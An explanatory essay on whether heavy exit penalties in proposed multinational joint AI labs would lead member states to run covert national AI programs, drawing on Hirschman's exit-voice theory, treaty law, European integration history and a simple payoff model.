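# Whether heavy exit penalties turn open withdrawal into covert parallel AI programs

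## Leaving a joint AI lab openly or in secret

In a joint AI lab, several states pool money, chips and staff to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) under shared rules. Researchers have published designs for such labs since at least 2023, often hoping to stop states from racing one another. Under the stricter designs, each member gives up the right to train advanced systems on its own, so leaving is a serious matter for both the departing state and the remaining members.

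Suppose a member has come to think that the lab no longer serves it. Perhaps the others keep outvoting it, or it fears that a rival will get more out of the shared models than it will. It can comply anyway. It can press for change from inside by complaint, bargaining or voting, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice. It can withdraw openly, which here means leaving by the agreed procedure, with public notice to the other members. Or it can stay in and run a covert parallel program: national work that breaks its obligations and that it hides from the rest. (The legal scholar Joseph Weiler's term for keeping membership while avoiding its obligations is selective exit.)

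An exit penalty is anything a member loses by withdrawing openly, whether the agreement sets the loss or other states impose it. Founders have a reason to want a heavy penalty, since it discourages members from leaving openly. But it doesn't make compliance more attractive, so a dissatisfied member may stay in the lab and run a secret program instead.

### What members would pool and forbid

The strictest published design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one highly secure facility, the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would support it collectively and share the benefits. They would also ban training runs elsewhere above a set amount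 of computation, order cloud providers to block such runs, and verify one another's enforcement. The suggested ceiling is 10^24 floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount, so a member that kept to the ceiling could not carry out even a run of that size at home. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) restated the plan and also gave the consortium the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

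Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss withdrawal, but they describe export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment that would apply to both non-signatories and "non-compliant signatory countries". A member that left lawfully would therefore face the same controls as one caught cheating. Leaving openly would be certain to trigger them, while cheating would do so only if other members found out. A departing state might also be unable to employ its own returning researchers on AI, because the consortium's scientists would sign clauses barring them from similar projects afterwards.

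A milder family of designs is modelled on Intelsat. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that members invested capital and paid for use, and in return received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technical data. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied support. The interim agreements disallowed regional satellite systems. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, kept the language of a single system but included a procedure for setting up separate ones. Domestic and then regional systems later competed with Intelsat. For a joint AI lab, the equivalent would be a declared national program, meaning work outside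 the lab that the rules permit and the other members know about. The paper leaves membership and enforcement in an AI version to later work and does not discuss withdrawal.

The philosopher William MacAskill turned the precedent into a plain-English draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%, with votes in proportion. Members would contribute money or services, and the project would own the resulting models. A member could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.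 This would give members a narrow but lawful route to a declared national program, which MAGIC does not offer above its ceiling.

MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause either, so a departing member's position has to be inferred from the terms for non-members. A non-member is "in good standing" if it trains nothing above the ceiling without permission and refrains from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. It then receives a fraction of the profits and may buy access to some models and trade in AI products. A state that left and kept to those limits would therefore lose its vote, its investor's share of the profits and its right to buy frontier chips, but it would still receive the benefits open to non-members. A state that left to train a large model of its own would lose all AI-related trade. The project would decide who is in good standing by a two-thirds vote, so a departing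 state would depend on the judgment of its former partners.

MacAskill's draft includes safeguards against a disloyal member, but they are meant for the possibility that the United States might seize the shared data centres once AGI exists. All founders would have access to kill switches for those data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted models. Neither safeguard would do much to stop a member from building AI elsewhere.

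The proposals are sketches that do not yet address withdrawal, so their lack of exit clauses should not be read as a decision to forbid it. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of how states would legislate and enforce their ban, and MacAskill calls the draft a work in progress.

### Whether such a lab exists in late 2026

One joint lab, of a much looser kind, is under construction. On 2 December 2026 European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission initiated it as an open, non-profit research lab. It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD. The participating countries also plan to give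 it 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously.

The project has moved slowly. In January, Bertuzzi's *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026) reported on what appears to be the same plan under an earlier name, with a launch due in late March. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. EFAI's founders want it to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes as an instrument for setting up projects across several EU countries more quickly. The consortium still needs approval, so no member can leave it yet.

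EFAI's founders present it as an addition to Europe's existing efforts, and their announcement also calls for continued support for existing companies and startups. A member of such a lab would have little reason to hide a national program. As of early December 2026, no government has announced talks on a lab that would forbid its members to train frontier models elsewhere, so covert programs are a problem only for labs that have been proposed but not created.

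The phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, can mislead because people use it for quite different things. PEX Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive* quotes a speech in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called a partnership to build AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres for scientists and companies, "akin to a CERN for AI". Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* uses it for a European research institute, and advises the institute's founders to move away from decisions by consensus. That would probably make the institute faster, but it would also produce outvoted members, who are the most likely to think about leaving.

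### What treaty law provides

States would presumably found a strict joint lab by treaty, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for ending treaties. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. In *Terminating Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer cites a random sample of 142 agreements in which 60% had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements had none. Exit clauses usually set a notice period of six or twelve months before a withdrawal takes effect. Most do not require the departing state to give reasons. Some arms control treaties do, but they generally let that state judge whether its reasons suffice.

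Article 56 governs treaties that have no exit clause, and it would cover both MAGIC and MacAskill's draft if states adopted them as they stand. No party may withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state withdrawing under either exception must give twelve months' notice.

It is hard to say whether the nature of a joint AI lab implies a right to leave. Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN commission that drafted the rules, tried in 1963 to sort treaties into those that a state may leave and those that continue indefinitely. He put treaties of technical cooperation and the founding charters of international organisations on the first list, and disarmament treaties on the second. The treaty for a joint AI lab with a ban on outside training resembles both kinds, since it sets up an organisation for technical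 work and its ban works like arms control. The drafters could not agree on Waldock's lists and settled for the vaguer wording of Article 56, so a member of such a lab could not be sure in advance that its open departure was lawful. Helfer adds that an exit attempt that does not meet the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, so the state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations.

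In practice, the effect of a withdrawal depends on how the other parties respond. The Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states walked out of the World Health Organization after the Second World War, although its constitution had no exit clause. They later rejoined, accepted the fiction that they had only stopped participating for a time, and paid part of the dues they had missed. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General and Human Rights Committee both rejected the move, and North Korea was filing reports under the covenant again by 2000.

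Two further rules matter to a state choosing between exit and concealment. Under Article 44, a state normally leaves the whole treaty or none of it, so a member could not lawfully drop the ban on national training and keep its share of the chips. Under Article 70, withdrawal frees a state from future duties but does not affect obligations and legal consequences that arose earlier. A departing member must continue to meet its obligations during the notice period, and it remains responsible for any breach it committed before its withdrawal took effect. Helfer regards these rules as a check on states that would use exit to escape the consequences of past violations. The drawback is that a member that has already begun a covert program cannot clear its record by leaving, and an open withdrawal might prompt the others to investigate its past conduct.

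### The hypothesis and its rivals

A state that leaves a joint AI lab can face several kinds of penalty. It may forfeit its contributions or equity and remain liable for its debts. It may also lose access to the lab's models, chips, data and staff. Other states may impose sanctions, from export controls on chips to a general exclusion from AI trade. Leaving may also damage the state's reputation, making others hesitate to enter new agreements with it.

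The hypothesis is that a higher exit penalty, all else equal, raises the number of covert parallel programs. The conditions held equal include the benefits of membership, the punishment for a discovered breach, the scope for declared national programs, and the detection probability, which is the chance that the other members discover a covert program before it succeeds. Finke (2026) argues similarly in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a signatory becomes more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, including a plausible way out. Finke offers this as a premise, without evidence, and is writing about treaties that cap AI training, where a violation could as easily be open as secret.

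The hypothesis is false if members of otherwise similar agreements run no more hidden programs under heavy exit penalties than under light ones. One exposed program under heavy penalties would not prove it, because even a state that is free to leave may stay and hide its program to keep its access to the lab while it builds its own capability. Historians can also count only the programs that somebody found, and an agreement with heavy exit penalties may have more inspectors to find them.

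Heavy penalties may instead work as intended, so that a member that would have left stays and does what it promised. From outside, this looks the same as a covert program that nobody has found. Or the member may stay and try to change the lab's rules. The penalty could make this harder, because a member that can't leave can't use the threat of leaving to bargain. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined.

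Where the rules allow it, a dissatisfied member may also hedge by running a declared national program, as Intelsat's members could after 1973. This gives it a fallback that it doesn't have to hide.

Finally, some states may refuse to join. A government that expects to want to leave later will study the exit terms closely before it signs, and the states that stay out may be the ones that would have cheated. Higher penalties could then make hidden programs rarer among members but national programs more common outside the lab, where its rules don't apply.

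## Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty applied to member states

Most later work on what unhappy members do starts from Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of the puzzles behind it was why the Nigerian railway kept performing badly although trucks competed with it for freight. The loss of customers didn't force the improvement economists would expect, because the railway could cover its losses with public money. The customers who switched to trucks were also the ones who would otherwise have complained loudest, so easy exit removed the people most likely to get the service repaired.

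Loyalty matters in the book because it keeps members who care about an organisation inside it long enough to try to change it. The loyal member stays partly in the hope of having some influence, so Hirschman didn't mean blind obedience.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) looked at societies that people could easily leave. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described them, families who thought a chief greedy or incompetent joined another band, and a band could change beyond recognition within months. Hirschman argued that people who can settle a dispute by moving away make little use of politics, and that the habit of leaving reinforces itself. Their groups also tend to stay small. If members could leave a joint AI lab freely, they might likewise walk out when they could have repaired the rules. The founders' wish for some exit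 penalty is therefore reasonable.

### What a high price of exit does to voice

Chapter 7 of the 1970 book presents the argument in a diagram, with a member's disagreement with the organisation on the horizontal axis and the member's use of effective voice on the vertical axis. Voice rises with disagreement. At some point a member without loyalty would leave. A loyal member stays, grows unhappier and complains harder, so the curve steepens. If this achieves nothing, the member threatens to leave, and voice jumps. If disagreement keeps growing, even the loyal member leaves. The distance between this point and the point where a member without loyalty would have left is a measure of loyalty.

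Hirschman regarded the threat to leave as one of a member's strongest means of influence, and heavy exit penalties take it away. Where these penalties exist, a member may fear punishment for even mentioning the idea of leaving. It would then make the threat only shortly before departing, or might not make it at all, so the other members would get little warning.

Formal work suggests that a member that cannot easily leave also gains less by complaining. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as costly and assumes that an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is also costly, but it earns members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. Suppose a member would be 10 units better off outside before any penalty. The leaders must then offer it at least 10 to stay. An exit penalty of 8 reduces that minimum to 2.

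Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, add a second condition. A government in their model gives way to complaints only if the people complaining could credibly leave and the government depends on them. In a joint AI lab, the Netherlands might meet both conditions, because its company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A member that contributed only money would be easier to replace, and a heavy exit penalty would make its threat to leave hard to believe.

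Hirschman thought the effect of a heavy exit penalty on voice depends on the organization. Most people are born into their family and nation, so joining requires nothing of them, but leaving may carry a heavy penalty. Since they expect to stay, they have reason to argue, and he thought the difficulty of leaving might even stimulate voice. Criminal gangs and totalitarian parties make heavy demands on people who join and impose heavy penalties on those who leave. They can repress both complaint and departure, but they then lose both signals that something is wrong. Hirschman suspected that this made them less durable than families and nations.

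Difficult entry can also delay complaints, because someone who gave up a lot to join is slow to admit that the group has gone wrong. Hirschman conjectured that such a member, once disillusioned, might fight harder for change than one who had joined easily. He and two psychologists published a design for an experiment to test this idea.

### Which kind of group a joint AI lab would be

A strict joint AI lab belongs with gangs and totalitarian parties if judged only by how heavily it penalizes exit. Under MAGIC, a state would give up its frontier projects on entry and face chip controls if it left. Membership would also make leaving harder even without a formal penalty. A state that had trained no large models for five years and had sent its best researchers to the shared facility would have to rebuild its own program before it gained anything from leaving.

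The comparison fails on repression, because a gang can hurt a member who complains, but a joint lab can't stop a government from complaining in its council, to the press or to its allies. The lab would normally give that government a vote as well. Members would probably speak as freely as citizens of a democracy, but their complaints might change nothing. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, for example, the United States could outvote all the other members combined on any question that needs only a simple majority.

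Leaving would also harm some members much more than others. The United States would still have its chip designers and AI companies if it left, so the others would have to take its threats to leave seriously. Hirschman made a related point in 1978 about American cities, where wealth and race determined who could move away, with terrible results for the places that people left. A penalty identical for every member of a joint lab would be hardest on states with little AI industry of their own, whose votes would also usually count for least.

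At the end of chapter 7, Hirschman observed that people can leave an organisation and still live with the consequences of what it does. Parents who move their child to a private school, for example, still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, a state that left the joint lab, even without penalty, would still be exposed to the economic and military effects of the lab's models. That exposure gives a dissatisfied member a reason to stay that is unrelated to penalties. It might stay to argue, or to follow the lab's progress while secretly building something of its own.

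### The member that stays and cheats

Hirschman's scheme has no separate category for a member that stays, seems content and breaks the rules. His main examples explain the omission. A railway's customers, for instance, owe it only the fare, so they have few obligations to evade. A state in a joint lab has more, because it has promised to do certain things and refrain from others.

*Review Article* (Barry, 1974) criticises the internal logic of Hirschman's book, partly for merging two decisions, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak up or keep quiet. The distinction is useful here because a member that stays and says nothing need not be loyal. It may be satisfied, or it may have given up on persuasion and begun a covert parallel program. A cheating state might also keep complaining about small matters, since sudden silence could look suspicious.

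The omission also hides a difference between loyalty and an exit penalty. Both delay departure, but loyalty also gives a member some reason to keep its promises, because a loyal member cares how the organisation fares. A penalty that applies only to leaving gives a member no such reason, though a founder using Hirschman's diagram might mistake it for a substitute for loyalty.

In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), Weiler distinguished a state's formal withdrawal from selective exit, which he thought was a much more common temptation in many international organisations, including the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Lawyers had concluded that a member could not legally leave the Community unilaterally, but Weiler doubted that the law would settle the matter. Members stayed because their economies and politics had become so entangled that leaving looked too damaging.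 The United Kingdom left in 2020 under an exit clause that the members had added after Weiler wrote.

A government practises selective exit whether it openly refuses to apply an unwelcome farming regulation or secretly trains a forbidden model. Weiler's account of how the Community dealt with selective exit is mostly about the open kind.

### How Europe narrowed selective exit

The Community's original means of enforcement was weak. Its executive, the Commission, could sue a member state before the European Court of Justice for failing to meet its obligations. Weiler lists the defects of this procedure. The Commission might have political reasons not to sue, it had too few staff to find every violation, and many violations were too small to justify the effort. If the Commission won, the court could only declare that the state was in the wrong, without imposing a sanction.

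The court got around this in two steps. In *Van Gend & Loos* (1963) it announced the doctrine of direct effect, under which individuals can rely on sufficiently clear Community rules in national courts. In *Costa v. ENEL* (1964) it added supremacy, under which Community law prevails over conflicting national law, even a law that the national parliament passes later. A government could no longer escape a Community rule by having its parliament pass a conflicting law.

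National courts enforced Community law. When a case depended on it, a national judge could ask the European Court how to interpret it, and a court of last resort had to. The national court then gave the final judgment. Weiler thought this decisive, because a Western democracy might ignore an international tribunal but could not disobey its own courts. Private parties also brought cases, small and large, for their own reasons, and in doing so they monitored governments across the Community. However, some violations never reached a court, and governments could exploit the delays.

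Meanwhile governments were increasing their voice. The founding treaty provided for majority voting among ministers after a transitional period. France objected and provoked a crisis in 1965, which ended with the Luxembourg Accord. In practice, the Accord let each member veto proposals that affected its very important interests. National officials also gained influence over drafting and carrying out policy, most of it taken from the Commission.

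Weiler connects the two developments. States that can't avoid a rule once it is adopted have much more reason to control what is adopted, and a state with a veto can tolerate strong courts because it can block unacceptable rules. He does not suggest that the judgments of 1963 and 1964 simply caused the French revolt, and he concedes that hard proof is difficult to find. His best evidence, which is only suggestive, is a 1975 British government report on membership that explained the direct application of Community law and then, in the next paragraphs, each member's ability to block decisions.

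### Why a lab without such courts differs

The proposals for joint AI labs include no comparable system of courts, and it isn't clear that one would catch a covert parallel program. European enforcement depended on people who noticed a violation and had something to gain by challenging it, such as importers who wanted a refund of an unlawful customs duty. Few people outside a secret training project would know it existed, and those inside would probably work for the state under secrecy laws, so a case might never reach a judge.

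A joint lab would therefore depend on its own inspectors and the other members' intelligence services, and this arrangement would have the weaknesses that Weiler found in the Commission's procedure. Inspectors might hesitate to accuse a member that supplied most of the money or chips. They would have limited staff, and a finding against a powerful state might have no consequences. Founders also cannot assume that every government will respect its own courts. Poland's long dispute with the EU over judicial independence showed that even an EU member may try to bring its judges under political control.

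The European Community limited selective exit but gave each government something close to a veto. The project in MacAskill's draft would give most members little power to block a decision, and its inspectors would have to find violations that a state was trying to hide. If exit were also heavily penalised, Weiler's reasoning suggests that dissatisfied members would turn to evasion, because their other options would be limited. This is an inference from one organisation, whose members also gained a great deal from trade.

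Copying the European bargain would mean slower decisions. The veto made the Community slow, and many people blamed it for the malaise of the period. Such delays could be more harmful in a lab that had to decide quickly whether to start a training run or lock down a dangerous model than they were in a customs union.

### What a state gains by leaving openly

Helfer (2005), a treaty lawyer, complained in *Exiting Treaties* that scholars of international relations used the single word "defection" for both leaving a treaty and cheating on it. They often used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The game has only two moves, so a state that gives notice and withdraws looks the same as one that cheats.

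The consequences for the state are quite different. Withdrawal is public by definition, while a breach is often secret. A state that withdraws properly does nothing unlawful, so the others can't use the treaty's own sanctions against it or answer with breaches of their own. But it gives up its seat, its vote and its part in monitoring the others. A state in breach keeps all of these for the time being. Even after the others discover a serious breach, the default rules of treaty law require them to agree unanimously before they end the treaty with the offender. (The founders of a joint lab could write in an easier way to expel a member.)

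Cheating is attractive to a dissatisfied member of a joint lab because it keeps its access to the shared models until the others find out and agree on a response, whereas a member that withdraws loses access at the end of the notice period. Helfer asks why a government would ever withdraw in public if it could cheat in private and probably get away with it.

Part of his answer concerns reputation. States can often cheat instead of leaving, so a state that announces its departure, follows the procedure and explains itself shows some respect for the rules. He expects the harm to its reputation to be modest if it joins many agreements and rarely leaves one. But he warns that abandoning a major organisation can do more lasting damage than breaking a single commitment. Leaving a joint AI lab would probably count as abandoning a major organisation, because the state would give up a whole set of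 shared obligations at once.

Withdrawal can also serve as voice, as it did when the United States left the International Labour Organization, under pressure from American labour groups, and later UNESCO. Each time it took its funding with it, and it stayed out of UNESCO from 1984 until 2003. UNESCO's constitution did not provide for withdrawal when Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland walked out in the 1950s. The United States successfully proposed an amendment to allow it, and used that right three decades later.

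These departures worked as voice partly because the organisations wanted American money back. Iceland, a smaller state, tried something similar when it left the whaling convention in 1992, set up a rival body with other whaling states, and rejoined ten years later. It could do this because it was able to keep whaling outside the convention. A state that could no longer buy chips after leaving a joint AI lab would have no such alternative, so its departure would put little pressure on the remaining members.

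The advantage of leaving lawfully also depends on what other states do outside the treaty. Helfer sees reasons for them not to punish a state for leaving lawfully. Doing so would make their own later exit riskier, and each would prefer that another state bear the cost of sanctions. The United States had laws allowing trade sanctions against whaling states, including those outside the convention, but according to the studies he cites, it never imposed them because it had larger interests at stake with countries such as Japan and Russia.

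He makes an exception for matters of high security. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency pointed out that the UN Security Council could still act against a state whose withdrawal threatened peace. Governments that had founded a lab because they thought frontier AI was dangerous would probably also see a member's departure as a threat. Members could then face a heavy penalty for leaving even if the treaty had a generous exit clause.

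Helfer's article comes closest to the hypothesis when it discusses how strict exit clauses should be. If leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Restrictions that are too heavy may deter states from signing, or "may lead to widespread treaty violations if the costs of compliance rise unexpectedly". A permissive clause gives states that would otherwise become habitual violators a way to leave. Helfer infers this from incentives. The article's data count withdrawals, so they can't show how many states stayed and cheated.

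### The case for making exit hard

The legal scholar John Setear used the theory of repeated games to argue for restricting exit from treaties in *An Iterative Perspective on Treaties* (1996). States in a Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each side 3 points a round, mutual defection gives 1, and a state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. A cheater then gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in every later round if the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation can last if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if the cheater could leave after its first success for an alternative worth 3 points a round, it would keep its gain and lose nothing in later rounds. Restrictions on exit keep the cheater in the game, where the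 other states can punish it.

The argument applies well to a state that takes the benefits of membership and then leaves. A member might wait for the joint lab to finish an important model, learn how it works, and give notice before sharing its own research. Fear of this could make the others hold back from the start. Helfer describes how investment treaties deal with a similar danger, that a government will attract foreign factories, leave the treaty and seize them. Many bar either state from withdrawing for ten years and continue to protect existing investments after withdrawal.

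The argument is much weaker against covert parallel programs. Retaliation works only if the other members know that a state has cheated, and keeping that state in the lab doesn't help them find out. It may even help the cheater, which keeps learning from the lab while the others keep cooperating with it. A restriction on exit therefore protects members from this kind of breach only if there is a fair chance of detecting it.

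Strict exit terms might also improve the membership. Helfer notes that a restrictive exit clause, or a complete ban on leaving, can discourage less serious states from signing. Those that do sign have accepted a real constraint and are more likely to mean what they promise. This would help a joint AI lab, where one bad member could copy the shared work.

Exit penalties deter the wrong insincere states. They keep out a government that expects to leave openly after a few years, but give little pause to one that plans from the beginning to cheat in secret, because it doesn't expect to face the penalty. Screening at the start also can't do much about a state that joins in good faith and changes its mind after an election or a surprising technical advance. Strict terms may also keep out states that the lab needs. Helfer points out that an easier exit can persuade more states to join and let them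 agree to deeper commitments, because each knows that it can leave if the bargain turns bad.

### Where secret cheating would pay

Which of these arguments matters most depends on what the members are trying to do together. Helfer draws on a distinction between coordination and collaboration. In a coordination problem, such as setting technical standards, states benefit from following the same rule even if they disagree about which is best. A state that secretly used a different standard would gain nothing, because the benefit comes from matching the others. If it dislikes the standard, it has good reason to object openly, and perhaps to leave openly with some allies and set up another.

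In a collaboration problem, such as arms control or limits on fishing, each state wants the others to restrain themselves while it does not. A state that secretly exceeds the limit gets extra missiles or fish and still benefits from the others' restraint. It gains by hiding the breach, since the others would stop restraining themselves if they knew.

A joint AI lab would face both coordination and collaboration problems. Choosing common safety tests and data formats is mostly coordination. A ban on outside training is a collaboration problem, because a member that secretly broke it could get ahead of states that kept to it. A state would have to hide more projects under a lower limit on national training, so MAGIC would create more occasions for covert work than MacAskill's draft, whose limit is a thousand times higher.

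The same exit penalty could therefore have opposite effects in different labs. It would tend to keep a dissatisfied state in the lab and arguing for change where the members mainly coordinate. But if the lab forbids work that a state would profit from doing alone, the state can also stay and do that work secretly. Its choice then depends on whether the certain loss from leaving exceeds the expected loss from being caught.

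## The choice between leaving and hiding as a model

A small model makes this comparison exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers in arbitrary units. It treats the member as a single decision-maker that chooses once and goes by average payoffs. The member has three options:

- Complying pays M, the value of honest membership.
- Leaving openly pays V − E. V is the value of being outside, including anything the state could then build in the open, and E is the exit penalty.
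- Hiding pays (1 − q)(M + H) − qS − C. With probability q the other members discover the program before it has paid off. The member then loses the benefits of membership and suffers a punishment S. Otherwise it keeps M and gains H, the value of the hidden program. It pays C, the cost of concealment, either way.

Hiding beats complying when (1 − q)(M + H) − qS − C is greater than M. Multiplying out and subtracting M from both sides gives

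(1 − q)H > q(M + S) + C.

The left side is the expected gain from the program, and the right side is the expected loss from discovery plus the cost of secrecy. The exit penalty, E, does not appear because a member that stays never incurs it. E affects only whether leaving is worthwhile. If leaving isn't worthwhile, the choice between complying and hiding depends on the other quantities.

### A worked example

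Let M = 10, V = 18, H = 12, S = 20 and C = 2. The payoff from hiding is then 20 − 42q. The table compares a light exit penalty of 5 with a heavy one of 12. The payoff from leaving is 13 under the light penalty and 6 under the heavy one.

| Detection probability | Payoff from hiding | Best choice, light penalty | Best choice, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.9 | hide | hide |
| 0.1 | 15.8 | hide | hide |
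| 0.2 | 11.6 | leave | hide |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | leave | comply |
| 0.5 | −1 | leave | comply |

At q = 0.2, the payoff is 11.6 for hiding and 10 for complying. The member leaves only if the exit penalty E is below 6.4, and any heavier penalty leads it to run a covert program instead. At q = 0.5, the payoff for hiding falls to −1, so the member leaves if E is below 8 and complies if E is above 8. Hiding has a higher payoff than complying only when q is below about 0.24.

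If the detection probability q is below about 0.05, the member hides even if leaving is free. So in this example a heavy exit penalty turns open withdrawal into a covert program only when q is between roughly 0.05 and 0.24. The range has width (V − M)/(M + H + S), so it is wider for a member with a lot to gain outside and narrower if the punishment for cheating is severe.

Founders could offer the member more to discourage it from hiding, but a member that hides also receives the concession until the others catch it. Each extra unit of M therefore narrows the gap between hiding and complying by only q. At q = 0.2 the gap is 1.6, and closing it would take 8 more units of M.

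A heavy exit penalty may also reduce M. In Gehlbach's model, such a penalty leaves members worse off even if it provokes them into organising. Suppose the other members respond to a heavy penalty by cutting the dissatisfied state's benefits, M, from 10 to 5. At q = 0.25, the state would have complied before the cut, but now hiding yields 5.75 and complying yields 5. The condition above leaves out E, which is correct only if E does not affect M.

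### Penalties that also fall on cheaters

Many exit penalties, like MAGIC's chip controls, would also fall on cheaters who are caught. If a caught cheater incurs E on top of S, raising E by one unit lowers the payoff from leaving by one and the payoff from hiding by only q. A heavier penalty still makes hiding more attractive relative to leaving, but it makes hiding less attractive relative to complying, so a large enough penalty can deter both leaving and hiding.

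The exit penalty E needed to make the member comply depends on q. In the example, when q = 0.2, the member leaves if E is below 8 and complies if E is above 8, so hiding is never its best choice. When q = 0.1, it leaves if E is below about 2.4, hides if E is between about 2.4 and 58, and complies only if E is higher. A penalty of 58 is nearly six times the value of honest membership, and founders may have no sanction that large.

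The worst arrangement is one where cheaters face no penalty beyond the exit penalty. With S = 0 and q = 0.2, the member hides at any E between 3 and 28. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) describes the general problem as one of marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that a heavier penalty gives to a worse offence. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Leaving a treaty lawfully is not an offence, but if a government expects the same treatment for leaving as for cheating, the penalties give it no reason to leave openly instead of cheating.

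The same reasoning applies to the size of a hidden program. Suppose that at q = 0.2 the member could run a bigger one, with H = 20 and C = 5. If the punishment stays at 20, the bigger program is worth 15 to the member and the smaller one 11.6. The punishment for the bigger program would have to rise to 37 to remove its advantage. Stigler therefore wanted expected penalties to increase with the offender's expected gain. He assumed that offenders weigh gains against penalties much as people choose occupations. That seems to describe a finance ministry fairly well, but perhaps not a government acting out of fear.

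He also observed that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because people can be punished without committing the crime. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest member 5% of the time, with the full consequences, the payoff from complying would fall from 10 to 8.5. At q = 0.25, where the payoff from hiding is 9.5, that drop is enough to change the member's choice.

### Lower sanctions for coming forward

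If open conduct should be penalized less than discovered cheating, the next question is how much less. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works this out for people who may do something harmful, such as polluting a river. An authority examines each person with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds has done harm. Someone who reports the act receives a smaller sanction r and avoids examination. Reporting is worthwhile if r is no more than ps.

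With a sanction of 20 and a one-in-five chance of examination, the right charge for reporting is 4. The number of harmful acts stays the same, because people expect to lose 4 whether they report or not, but the authority saves the cost of examining those who come forward. The discount for reporting has to be largest where detection is least likely. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small.

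Their basic model assumes that people are indifferent to risk, know the probability of examination, face accurate examiners, and get the same benefit from the act whether or not they report it. The last assumption fails for a joint AI lab, because a polluter that confesses has already had its benefit, while a state that leaves gives up M and the chance of H in exchange for V. The equivalent rule is therefore to set the exit penalty E so that leaving is worth exactly as much as hiding, rather than to set it equal to qS.

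In the example this gives E = 42q − 2, which is 2.2 at q = 0.1, 6.4 at q = 0.2 and 10.6 at q = 0.3. At q = 0.3 the member still complies, because leaving with that penalty yields only 7.4. Under this rule a member leaves only if it would otherwise have hidden, so the lab loses no honest member by lowering the penalty that far. The rule also lets founders set a higher exit penalty if they get better at detection. A government that dislikes risk might accept a somewhat higher known penalty to avoid the risk of being caught.

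The savings would probably be smaller than in the original setting. Kaplow and Shavell note that self-reporting saves little where officers must stay posted anyway, as when police watch a road for speeding. Likewise, a lab that wanted to know what a former member was building would have to keep watching it.

### Spending to avoid detection

A member can also lower q by spending more on secrecy. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added this possibility to the standard theory of law enforcement and found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best, because offenders waste resources avoiding it.

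In the example, lowering q is worth M + H + S, or 42, per unit of probability. Suppose q is 0.3, so that hiding is worth 7.4 and the member would comply. If another 4 units of spending on concealment would reduce q to 0.1, hiding would be worth 11.8 and the member would hide. If S were 40, the same spending would raise the value of hiding to only 9.8, and the member would comply. A heavier punishment therefore makes hiding less attractive overall, even after the member has chosen the best available concealment. But it also gives the members that still hide a stronger reason to hide well, so inspectors will find them less often.

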